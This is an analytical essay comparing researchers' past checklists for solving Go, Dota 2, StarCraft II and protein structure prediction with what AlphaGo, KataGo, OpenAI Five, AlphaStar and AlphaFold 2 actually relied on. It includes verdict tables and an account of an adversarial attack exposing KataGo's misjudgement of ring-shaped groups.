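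AlphaGo Zero had to discover ladders for itself. Its builders report that after 3 hours it was grabbing stones like a human beginner, and that after 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. It learned ladders only much later in training, which is surprising because they are among the first things people learn. One possible reason is that a ladder's outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, so ladders are hard to learn from local patterns even though they are easy to explain. KataGo's developer went back to giving the network some ladder information by hand. With this and several other changes, KataGo learns far more efficiently than earlier programs of its kind. Knowledge can therefore be worth building in even when a system could learn it.

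### Encircled groups and life-and-death judgement

Bouzy and Cazenave considered life and death the major obstacle in computer Go. AlphaGo Zero had no module for it, though its games suggest that it learned the skill. Good results in ordinary games are only weak evidence of that, and a better test would use positions that ordinary games rarely produce.

Wang and colleagues found such positions by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's parameters. The first attacker beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This method has little to do with life and death, and the researchers then blocked it and trained a second attacker.

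The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large group in the shape of a ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger in time, and the attacker captures the whole ring. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games. With enough search to be much stronger than any person, it lost 95.7%. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72%.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same strategy beats other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to use it without computer help. KataGo also stayed vulnerable after additional training against the attack. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network, though these experiments don't show whether later programs still have it.

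I think life-and-death judgement was only partly bypassed, so I would split the item, as "planning" had to be split for OpenAI Five. KataGo probably has some judgement that works for the groups that come up in normal play, since it could hardly beat professionals otherwise. It clearly lacks a general ability to tell when a group is in danger that also covers rings. The experts who use the attack can see that the ring is going to die, so they have an ability that KataGo did without. We don't know that the hand-written modules of 2001 would have done better, because they also failed on many groups that were only partly surrounded.

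The result also bears on what "solved" means in Go. Bouzy and Cazenave had noticed that the best programs of their day played like average club members in their first few games against a person, but like beginners once the person had learned their weaknesses. They thought this gap made any forecast risky. In the verdicts below, "solved" means winning a short match, as AlphaGo did against Lee.

### Verdicts on the Go list

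The forecast of a more complex cornerstone could refer to the algorithm that programmers design or to what the program learns. It was wrong about the algorithm, since Monte Carlo tree search takes four short steps and AlphaGo Zero needs only one network and a search. It was more accurate about what the program learns, since the network fills millions of parameters that nobody can read as rules. But Bouzy and Cazenave were discussing algorithms and expected future programs to link the best existing methods together, so the first reading is closer to what they meant.

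Fotland's list included neither random games nor learning from self-play. Bouzy and Cazenave discussed both but gave them a minor role, so calling these methods "unlisted" is not quite accurate in their case.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written modules for capture and connection | Bypassed | AlphaGo had a few simple inputs of this kind, and AlphaGo Zero had none |
| Life-and-death judgement in ordinary positions | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | It shows in AlphaGo Zero's games, but without probing or an intervention to confirm it |
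| Life-and-death judgement for groups of any shape | Bypassed | KataGo is superhuman and misjudges rings |
| Influence and territory | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | The evidence is again AlphaGo Zero's games |
| Separate tactical and strategic levels | Bypassed as a design | Whether the networks form such levels internally is undecided |
| Combinatorial game theory | Bypassed | Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero splits the board into separate games |
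| A large store of hand-written patterns and rules | Bypassed | AlphaGo had less than earlier programs, and AlphaGo Zero had none |
| Knowledge from human play | Needed at first | AlphaGo learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero did without them |
| Selective search | Needed | Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network falls well short of the version that beat Lee, though KataGo's may come closer |
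| Brute-force search (Hsu) | Bypassed | AlphaGo examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue |

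## Dota 2 and planning over long horizons

OpenAI explained in 2019 that it had picked Dota 2 because the game seemed out of reach of existing reinforcement learning. Its researchers expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, but they built a system that succeeded without it, and they credited its success to scale. In Go, by contrast, the experts who wrote the checklists did not build AlphaGo.

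OpenAI published this expectation only after it had results, and people can misremember what they used to think. But an earlier forecast from outside the company suggests the belief was common. In August 2017, OpenAI showed a bot that beat professionals one on one. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the reinforcement learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) responded that current approaches could not solve the full game, and noted that such systems tended to lack long-term planning. When OpenAI Five beat an amateur team ten months later, Irpan was most surprised that a standard learning method could handle such long games.

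### Why long games seemed to need a hierarchy

OpenAI Five chooses an action 7.5 times per second, or about 20,000 times in a typical game. Berner and colleagues compare this with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. So many choices make it hard to work out which led to a win, because most barely matter on their own. They also make it hard to discover good strategies, because an untrained system acts at random, and thousands of random actions will almost never add up to a coordinated attack.

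Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses both problems by giving the system longer actions to choose from. A lower level learns routines such as walking to another part of the map or attacking a tower, and an upper level chooses among them. If the upper level chose once a minute, it would make only 45 choices per game. Researchers had already used such methods successfully on Atari games.

This is a good argument that a hierarchy is useful, but a weaker one that it is required. A longer game makes the learning signal noisier, but if the noise grows only in proportion to the game's length, a system can compensate by playing proportionally more games. This takes a lot of computation but no new idea.

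### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five uses a single network to choose every basic action, with no upper level above it. Five copies of the network control the five heroes. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, which helps because much of the map is out of sight.

The learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), was already in use elsewhere. The network plays part of a game and also estimates how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than this estimate, it has a positive advantage, *A*, and training makes it more likely. Let *r* be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

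min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*),

where "clip" replaces any value of *r* outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. The system therefore gains nothing by making a successful action more than 20% likelier on the strength of one batch of play. Without such a limit, a few lucky games could change its strategy too much.

The network played 80% of its training games against the current version of itself and 20% against older versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat strategies it had stopped using.

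How far ahead the system looks for rewards depends on a number called the discount factor, γ. A reward that arrives *k* steps later counts for γ<sup>*k*</sup> of an immediate one. Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

*H* = *T* / (1 − γ),

where *T* is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. OpenAI gradually raised the horizon to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. In the paper that introduced PPO, according to OpenAI, even the longest setting halved a reward's value every half second. With that setting, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a millionth of its value, so no system could learn to prepare an attack minutes in advance. Some of the pessimism about long games may have come from experience with short horizons.

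Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by continuing to train a skilled version of the system with different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller.

Each piece of training data was only 34 seconds long. At the end of each piece, the network's estimate of future reward replaced the actual rewards from the rest of the game. As these estimates improved, information about late consequences gradually spread back to the choices that led to them.

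### Hand-designed rewards and team spirit

OpenAI Five received rewards for many events besides winning. A win was worth 5 points, destroying a tower 2.25 to 4.5, and earning a unit of gold 0.006. Each hero death subtracted 1 point. Team members set these values at the start of the project, based on what they knew about the game.

OpenAI did not build an upper level of the system to set sub-goals, but its staff wrote many sub-goals into the rewards. The rewards therefore supplied some of what a hierarchy was supposed to provide. For example, the system earned points for destroying a tower, so it didn't have to learn from wins and losses alone that towers matter.

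Berner and colleagues tried a small training run with rewards based only on winning or losing. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80% of games. A hand-written bot scored about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. The network can therefore learn to play reasonably well without the extra rewards, though much more slowly, but nobody knows whether it could reach championship level that way.

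Another setting, "team spirit", controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × ρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit. At 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at 1 they split everything equally. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Low values worked better at first, probably because each hero got clearer feedback on its own fighting.

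Irpan had also expected the heroes to need some communication, such as being told what the others had just done. The June 2018 version had no communication channel. Irpan's explanation was that each hero could see its teammates' positions, health and spells in enough detail to work out their actions. But the final version combined part of the processed inputs of all five copies of the network. Those inputs included each hero's previous action, so the network may have received roughly what Irpan had in mind. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the network needed this information.

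### Scripts, hero selection and surgery

The description "existing methods plus scale" also leaves out a good deal of hand-written help. Scripts bought items, chose abilities, controlled the courier that delivers items, and decided which items a hero kept ready for use. During training, OpenAI varied the shopping lists using statistics from human games, the only human game data in the system.

A conventional program also helped choose the heroes. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could calculate the network's estimated chance of winning for every pair. A search program then picked heroes, assuming the opponents would make their best available choices, which gave the system explicit look-ahead for this one strategic decision. After Team OG's first pick in the opening game, the estimate rose from 53% to 65%.

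The small number of heroes made the task easier. Before the championship match, OpenAI spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes, but it reached only about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones. In a separate test of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. It is unclear which result better predicts how the system would have done in the full game.

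OpenAI also had to keep changing the network during training, because the game received updates and the team kept adding features. The team called these changes "surgery" and made more than twenty of them. When engineers added a new input, for example, they set the parameters connecting it to the rest of the network to zero. The network then behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new information. Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that starting again after each major change would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

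### How much of the improvement was scale

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and attributes the first loss to "various high-level strategic pushes" by the human team. According to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), the system made more kills in that game but seemed to lack the humans' long-term strategy. Someone who believed a hierarchy was necessary could have taken these games as confirmation.

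Eight months later the system beat the world champions, still without a hierarchy. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation. In total, the system had used 800 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second) and had played 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from 10,000 in August. It won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

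This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation, because OpenAI also enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters three days after the second loss, and added inputs and actions over the following months.

A second training run, called Rerun, gives a better idea of how much those changes mattered. OpenAI started it from scratch with the final design. Rerun used only 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the system that had beaten the champions. By OpenAI's figures, the version that lost in August had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. A better design and training schedule therefore seem to account for much of the improvement that OpenAI credited to scale. The figures are rough because repeated surgery makes it hard to say which computation to count. Rerun's win rate also comes from games against another program.

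Using that much computation also took careful engineering. Berner and colleagues found that training slowed considerably if the data was even a few minutes out of date. Training on the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and doing so eight times could prevent the system from becoming competent at all.

In the public trial after the championship match, 29 of the 3,193 teams beat the system, winning 42 games between them. Leaving out abandoned games lowers the system's win rate only from 99.4% to 99.0%. This is good evidence that there was no easy trick that any strong team could find. But OpenAI then retired the system from competition, so nobody had months to search for a flaw like KataGo's failure to handle ring-shaped groups of stones.

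### Whether planning co-emerged

The best evidence on planning comes from *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, the probing study by Jonathan Raiman, Susan Zhang and Filip Wolski. Its decoders are the small networks that read the system's memory. For a decoder that predicts the fall of a tower, the correct answer at time *t* is

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(γ × *y*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

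where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the tower is about to fall and 0 otherwise. The answer is therefore close to 1 just before the event and lower the further away it is. Here γ is 1 − 1/900, which gives a horizon of two minutes. Berner and colleagues add that training these decoders did not change the main network, so it had not learned to store the information for their benefit.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play and also applied them to the match against OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

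Dropping the prediction is consistent with a change of plan, but also with a good forecast, since a defended tower is less likely to fall. An experienced spectator might have made both predictions just by looking at the map. Raiman and colleagues don't report how well a decoder would do if it saw only the current state of the game. If it did equally well, the memory might contain a detailed picture of the present rather than a plan.

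The timing of the improvement also fits poorly with the planning interpretation. The decoders predicted the team's own targets best at about version 10,000 of 56,000, although later versions allowed correct predictions further ahead. Rerun's skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000. Much of this later progress must have come from something other than these signs of planning becoming more reliable.

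The horizon experiment provides some independent support, because the system plays better when training gives more weight to distant rewards. But this doesn't show that the system considers possible futures as it plays, since habits that usually help ten minutes later would produce the same result.

### Whether fast, precise control won the games

Perhaps OpenAI Five's strategy was mediocre and it won because it fought so well. It received every visible unit's position and health at once, while a person has to click around the map for some of this. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) points out that it could also calculate the exact range of its attacks.

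Players who lost to the system in August 2018 described this advantage in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. One recalled a courier delivering a healing item at the right moment and the hero using it instantly, which the player thought no human could have done. Another thought the system benefited from rules that excluded illusions, which are fake copies of heroes, because it never had to guess which opponent was real. The players had more success with invisibility, and the system often placed wards, which reveal hidden parts of the map, in unhelpful spots. In Ellis's *AI hangs some of the world's top Dota 2 players out to dry*, OpenAI's David Farhi said the system still seemed to react much faster to shocks.

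Reaction speed alone is unlikely to explain the championship win. OpenAI had slowed the system's reactions from 80 milliseconds to about 200 before The International, where the system lost. When it beat OG, its reactions averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests. The June 2018 version was also only average at last-hitting (landing the final blow on a unit to earn gold), which depends heavily on timing. Yet its choice of targets already resembled a common professional strategy.

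A direct test would be to slow the system down further and see whether it still won. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports a similar test for a team shooting game. The program's chance of winning was unaffected at response times of up to 375 milliseconds but dropped to 85% at 448. Berner and colleagues report no such test for Dota 2, where precise control may matter more or less. Extra training could also have improved both the system's control and its strategy, so we can't tell from the win over OG how much each contributed.

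### Verdicts on the Dota 2 list

These verdicts apply to the restricted version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played. AlphaStar, which learned from human replays and from playing against a league of varied opponents, is a separate test of some of the same expectations.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Bypassed | One network chose every basic action, though it may have formed levels internally |
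| A new learning algorithm | Bypassed | PPO already existed |
| Long-term planning | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | Decoders could predict attacks, but no intervention shows that the system used a plan |
| Communication between heroes | Undecided | An early version beat amateurs without it, but the final one shared some information |
| Scale | Needed, and unlisted | Both championship-level versions used enormous amounts of play, though Rerun needed far less than the original |
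| Hand-designed rewards | Undecided, and missing from OpenAI's stated expectation | Play without them was competent, but nobody tested this at championship level |
| Scripted items and hero selection | Undecided, and unlisted | OpenAI never removed them |
| Surgery on a running model | Needed at first, and unlisted | Rerun did without it, but used a design developed with its help |
| Faster and more precise control than a person's | Undecided | Nobody tested the final system with this advantage removed |

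## StarCraft II and reasoning about an opponent

Researchers had listed what StarCraft and similar games would require long before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019. In 2003 Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called for AI research on real-time strategy games, in which players build economies and armies simultaneously instead of taking turns. In a longer version of the call, Buro and Furtak, in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, explained the main challenges:

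- **Adversarial real-time planning:** looking ahead in a simplified version of the game, because there are far too many small movements to search through.
- **Decision making under uncertainty:** sending out scouts and acting on plausible guesses about what the enemy is doing.
- **Opponent modelling and learning:** spotting an opponent's weakness within a couple of games, as people do.
- **Spatial and temporal reasoning:** understanding terrain and the timing of actions.
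- **Resource management:** dividing income between defence, attack and new technology.
- **Collaboration:** coordinating with allies, including human ones.

Buro and Furtak describe a game in which trees sealed off every player's starting position and the most important gold mine lay outside. Human players soon realised they had to cut through the trees at once. The computer player started chopping only after it had run out of gold, and lost. Buro and Furtak still thought there was a good chance of a strong system "within a couple of years".

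A decade after Buro's call, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, grouped the challenges into planning, learning, uncertainty, spatial and temporal reasoning, the use of domain knowledge, and task decomposition. They thought a system had to address "most, if not all" of them together, which is close to claiming that all were necessary. They estimated that a player chooses among at least 10<sup>50</sup> combinations of orders at any moment, and said that techniques for planning on this scale did not yet exist. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, suggested that people cope by thinking in hierarchies. The same idea led researchers to expect that Dota 2 would need hierarchical reinforcement learning.

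### Bots built from modules

Programmers applied this analysis directly when they built programs, called bots, to play the original StarCraft. They usually wrote separate modules for strategy (minutes of play), tactics (about half a minute) and the second-by-second control of units. Other modules analysed the terrain or gathered information about the enemy.

Ontañón and colleagues found two ways to connect the modules. In some bots, a higher module gave orders to a lower one, while in others, modules for separate jobs such as scouting and gathering resources worked side by side. Skynet, which won the leading annual competition in 2011 and 2012, combined both methods and had three layers. UAlbertaBot had an extra module to stop the others from giving the same unit contradictory orders. It also searched for efficient build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units),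 but most bots followed a fixed script at the highest level.

People beat these bots easily. Oriol Vinyals, a former competitive player who later co-led the AlphaStar project, beat Skynet 2–0 in 2011. A year later a stronger player, Bakuryu, ran a few small units around Skynet's base while its soldiers and half its workers chased them without catching them. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that no bot could watch an opponent and devise a new plan in response.

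The competitions also showed that StarCraft has no single best strategy. In 30 rounds in 2011, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot 26 times, UAlbertaBot beat a bot called AIUR 29 times, and AIUR beat Skynet 19 times. A program that learns only to beat its latest opponent could cycle through strategies like these without getting better.

### How AlphaStar plays and learns

AlphaStar uses one network for both strategy and tactics, rather than separate modules. The network receives a list of visible units and an overview map, and at each step it has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions. Vinyals and colleagues made this manageable by having the network choose each action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Each choice depends on the earlier ones.

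A transformer relates every unit to every other unit. A pointer network then picks units from a list, so it can handle armies of different sizes. "Scatter connections" combine unit information with the map, and a recurrent memory stores information from earlier observations.

Training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The network learned to predict human actions from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. It also learned to follow a summary of a player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units. This stage alone produced a system that ranked above 84% of players.
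2. **Reinforcement learning.** The system received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It paid a penalty for moving too far from the imitation network's choices. In some games it also earned rewards for following a strategy from a human replay. In the final test on the official server, it chose its own strategies.
3. **The league.** The second stage took place in a league of 12 learning agents, which regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as future opponents. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players.

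The league had three main agents, one for each race. It also had three main exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the imitation network so that they would look for new weaknesses.

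A main agent played 35% of its games against current agents. In half of its games, it met a past player with a probability proportional to

(1 − *w*)<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *w* is its chance of beating that player and *p* is a positive constant. It therefore spent most of these games on opponents it struggled against, and none on those it always beat. The remaining games were mostly against exploiters and older versions that it had forgotten how to beat.

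### Human replays and exploration

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in the simplified training set-up described earlier. The results for human data were:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

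AlphaGo used human games mainly at the start and to suggest moves, while AlphaStar also used them to guide its reinforcement learning throughout. With that guidance, reinforcement learning added 604 points, compared with only 84 when human data supplied just the starting point.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration, meaning the search for strategies worth learning. Suppose a system fights well with ground units. When it first tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will steer it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well.

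AlphaStar therefore relied on human replays instead of a general solution to exploration. OpenAI Five used no replays, but its builders also helped it find good strategies, by rewarding it for sub-goals such as destroying towers.

Neither checklist names exploration as a separate challenge, perhaps because the researchers expected programs to find strategies by planning. Ontañón and colleagues did list learning from replays as an open problem, and they were right that knowledge from replays would be valuable.

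### Whether the league solved the problem on the lists

Adding main exploiters to the simplified league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The rating formula implies that agents from the full league would win about three in four games against those trained without exploiters. But the test opponents included agents from a full league, which may have favoured agents trained in one.

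Ordinary self-play achieved a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the mixed method's 1,540. But agents trained with self-play forgot more about how to beat their own past versions. Their lowest win rate against those versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained with the mixed method.

Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included an exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. The exploiters found many specialised strategies, and the main agents learned to cope with most of them.

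The league is thus a built-in answer to the lack of a dominant strategy, a problem that Ontañón and colleagues had recognised. They were partly right, since DeepMind worked on this problem separately rather than leaving it to general training. But they had wanted a bot that would observe its opponent and invent a counter-strategy during the game. The league prepares an agent for many opponents in advance, which reduces the need to work out what a particular one is doing.

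DeepMind also dealt with hidden information partly through training. As AlphaStar learned, the part that estimated who was winning also received the opponent's observations. In a separate test against fixed opponents, the system won 82% of games with this extra information and 22% without it. AlphaStar didn't need this part after training, so it had no access to hidden information in real matches.

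The design of the network also mattered. In tests of imitation alone, a network with the pointer network beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 36% of games. Adding the transformer raised this to 71%, and adding scatter connections raised it to 87%. These are general-purpose parts, but DeepMind chose them to suit a game with many units spread over a map.

### Weakness against unfamiliar strategies

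In a *Nature* article reprinted by Scientific American, Churchill thought StarCraft was far from solved and that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Vinyals and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary, because the main agents kept improving against 17 human strategies that the researchers used only for testing. One was the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds cannons next to the enemy's base.

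*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on 90 replays, describes a person beating AlphaStar with a small variation on the cannon rush. The player put a cannon between two other buildings in a narrow space, and AlphaStar's workers divided their attack and failed to destroy the cannon. In another game, AlphaStar spent several minutes repeatedly advancing on invisible enemy units and retreating. It could have produced a unit that detects them, but never did.

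Liu attributes such failures to a lack of reasoning and planning. For example, when an air raid achieved little, AlphaStar tried it again. As the Zerg race, it used much the same strategy in 93% of games. A fixed strategy can be sensible against strangers, so that figure alone is weak evidence of a lack of reasoning. AlphaStar's failure to respond to invisible units is stronger evidence, because it clearly needed to respond and had the means to do so.

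Opponent modelling mattered less for AlphaStar than it would between professional rivals, because AlphaStar played anonymously. Its parameters stayed fixed between games, so it reached Grandmaster without the quick learning that Buro and Furtak had listed.

### The dispute over speed and precision

People first objected to AlphaStar's speed after its matches in December 2018, when it beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. That version could see all visible units without moving a camera, and MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use one. In the December matches, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, fewer than MaNa's 390, and DeepMind credited its wins to better decisions. But DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar sometimes had faster bursts of effective actions than either player.

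The Grandmaster version viewed the game through a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. TLO, who helped write the paper, said its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". Liu argues that these limits did not make the contest fair. Because people repeat many clicks that have no effect, Liu counted only effective actions in the games AlphaStar played as the Protoss race. AlphaStar averaged 182 per minute and its opponents 154. Without camera movements, the averages were about 124 and 78.

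Liu adds that AlphaStar could select its own units outside the camera's view and never misclicked. In one game, its workers fought off attackers while the injured ones retreated, all within seconds. A person would have struggled just to select the right workers.

The interface cannot explain the whole result, because the version trained only by imitation used the same interface and ranked far lower. But the later training may have taught AlphaStar to exploit precise control as well as to choose better strategies. Vinyals and colleagues found that tighter speed limits made AlphaStar considerably weaker. Looser limits also made it weaker, possibly because it then spent more of its practice on fighting and less on varied strategies.

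Quick, accurate control is arguably part of being good at StarCraft, so it is fair to count it in AlphaStar's favour as a player. But a system that wins battles through control has less need for the planning and opponent modelling on the checklists, so its wins are a weak test of them. Liu proposes a better test, which is to make the system's control worse than a person's and see whether it still wins.

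### Later systems

Two systems, SCC and TStarBot-X, followed AlphaStar's approach. Liu reports that SCC beat professional players in 2020, but infers that it had no camera and made about 295 effective actions per minute. TStarBot-X was weaker and included some hand-written rules. Neither result settles the dispute about control.

More recent work often uses language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes a text version of StarCraft II that leaves out detailed unit control and focuses on strategy. According to the paper, earlier agents for this kind of play did not learn from their own games in a structured way. Buro and Furtak had made a similar complaint.

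In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models one hour each to write a bot for the original StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote bots that won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots. The benchmark tests programming under a short deadline, so it is weak evidence of how well the model itself could learn to play.

### Verdicts on the StarCraft lists

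These verdicts apply to Grandmaster-level play against people who did not know they were facing AlphaStar.

| Component | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning by explicit search | Bypassed | AlphaStar had no search module |
| Long-term planning as an ability | Undecided | It built economies that paid off later, but the ablations do not test for plans |
| Opponent modelling during play | Bypassed | It adapted poorly to some opponents and still reached Grandmaster |
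| Quick learning between games | Bypassed | Its parameters stayed fixed |
| Decision making under uncertainty | Undecided | It played well with hidden information, but nobody tested what it inferred about the enemy |
| Spatial and temporal reasoning | Undecided | Suitable network parts helped, but Liu found units stuck in front of blocked entrances |
| Resource management | Co-emerged, on weak evidence | It ran an economy without a module for it, after learning from human replays |
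| Collaboration | Undecided | AlphaStar played one against one |
| Knowledge from human play | Undecided between needed and needed at first | AlphaStar relied on replays, but another design might not |
| Task decomposition into modules | Bypassed | One network made every decision, though it may have formed levels internally |
| League training | Undecided, and unlisted as a method | It improved play, but nobody tested whether Grandmaster level required it |
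| A way to explore strategies | Undecided, and unlisted | Human replays supplied one, so AlphaStar did not test a general solution |

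## Protein structure and the role of physics

The checklists for games came largely from watching people play. Nobody can look at a string of amino acids and see what shape it will take, so protein researchers drew up their lists from physics and evolution instead.

A protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid, and some chains fold within microseconds. Sequencing has become cheap, but working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. A prediction program has to take the sequence and return the position of every atom.

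Physics gives a reason to think this is possible, because a chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. A program that could calculate the free energy of any shape could look for the minimum. In *The Protein Folding Problem*, Chan and Dill (1993) introduced the task as one that requires "basic knowledge of molecular forces" and sophisticated programs to search for the right configuration.

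### What protein researchers put on the list

*The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) reviewed the field eight years before AlphaFold 2 and discussed five things that a predictor might use.

One requirement was an accurate energy function. Simulations use a force field, an approximate formula that adds up effects such as the attraction between opposite charges. The program calculates the forces on all the atoms, moves them a tiny step, and repeats. A custom-built supercomputer had folded 12 small proteins this way, to within 4.5 ångström of their measured shapes. The method worked only for small, simple proteins, and Dill and MacCallum called for better force fields.

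They also wanted faster search, because a chain can take an enormous number of shapes. In 1968 Cyrus Levinthal asked how a protein finds the right one so quickly. The usual answer is that the energy landscape is shaped like a funnel, so random steps that mostly lead downhill soon reach the bottom. Dill and MacCallum pointed out that this idea had not yet improved computer search. A landscape that looks smooth overall can still be rough at the scale of a simulation's steps.

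A third item was knowledge of folding pathways. The field had no general theory that could predict how fast a given protein would fold, or by what route. Dill and MacCallum treated this as a separate problem from predicting structure, so it is only loosely a claim about what structure prediction requires.

The other two items draw on data. A template is the known structure of a protein with a similar sequence, which a program can copy and adjust. Covariation is the tendency of two positions in a protein to change together as it evolves. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit until the other changes too. A program can therefore compare many related sequences to predict which positions touch.

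Dill and MacCallum mentioned covariation in one clause, as a recent development that promised better accuracy. They wrote that all successful predictors relied on similar sequences having similar structures, but they thought it "critical" to improve physics-based methods and depend less on known structures. They wanted this partly for purposes other than predicting structures, such as studying how proteins move. In the 2010 CASP contest, the best predictions were accurate enough to guide drug discovery for only about 10% of the proteins.

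Methods that used covariation did better in later contests. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a network that estimated the distances between amino acids from related sequences, as *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes. It turned these estimates into an energy-like score for each protein and adjusted the chain to improve the score. It still used a search and an energy function, but it derived that function from data rather than from the laws of physics.

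### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

DeepMind redesigned the system completely for the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 works in five steps:

1. **Alignment.** The program searches databases for sequences of related proteins and lines them up in a table, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. It can also look up a few templates.
2. **Pair representation.** A second table has an entry for every pair of positions. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to describe how the two amino acids relate, including how far apart they are.
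3. **Evoformer.** A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables. In every block, the alignment passes information to the pair table, and the pair table influences how the network reads the alignment.
4. **Structure module.** Each amino acid starts as a separate rigid triangle at the same point in space, and the module moves and rotates the triangles into place. It can break the chain temporarily, which lets it correct one part without dragging the rest along.
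5. **Recycling.** The network takes its own output as a new input and runs again, for four passes in all.

The Evoformer's triangle updates exploit a fact about distances. If positions *i* and *j* are both close to *k*, they can't be far from each other. One of these updates, triangle multiplication, revises the entry *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> by adding information from every possible third position:

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a*(*z*<sub>*ik*</sub>) × *b*(*z*<sub>*jk*</sub>),

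where *a* and *b* are functions that the network learns. The other update, triangle attention, also works on groups of three but learns which third positions to focus on.

DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new network on a mixture of real structures and the most confident predictions. During training the network also had to fill in hidden entries of the alignment, which encouraged it to discover covariation without the hand-designed statistics of earlier programs.

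The system uses conventional physics only at the end, when a force field adjusts the finished structure. Jumper and colleagues found that this step removes unrealistic bonds and overlaps but does not make the prediction more accurate. They still say their design combines the physical and evolutionary approaches, because they built geometric knowledge into the network. But that knowledge concerns how objects can fit together in space and includes little about the forces that hold a protein together.

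In the contest, AlphaFold 2's error across all atoms, not only the backbone, was 1.5 ångström, compared with 3.5 for the best rival method. It also did well outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 ångström on several thousand protein chains that differed substantially from its training data.

### Which parts AlphaFold 2 relied on

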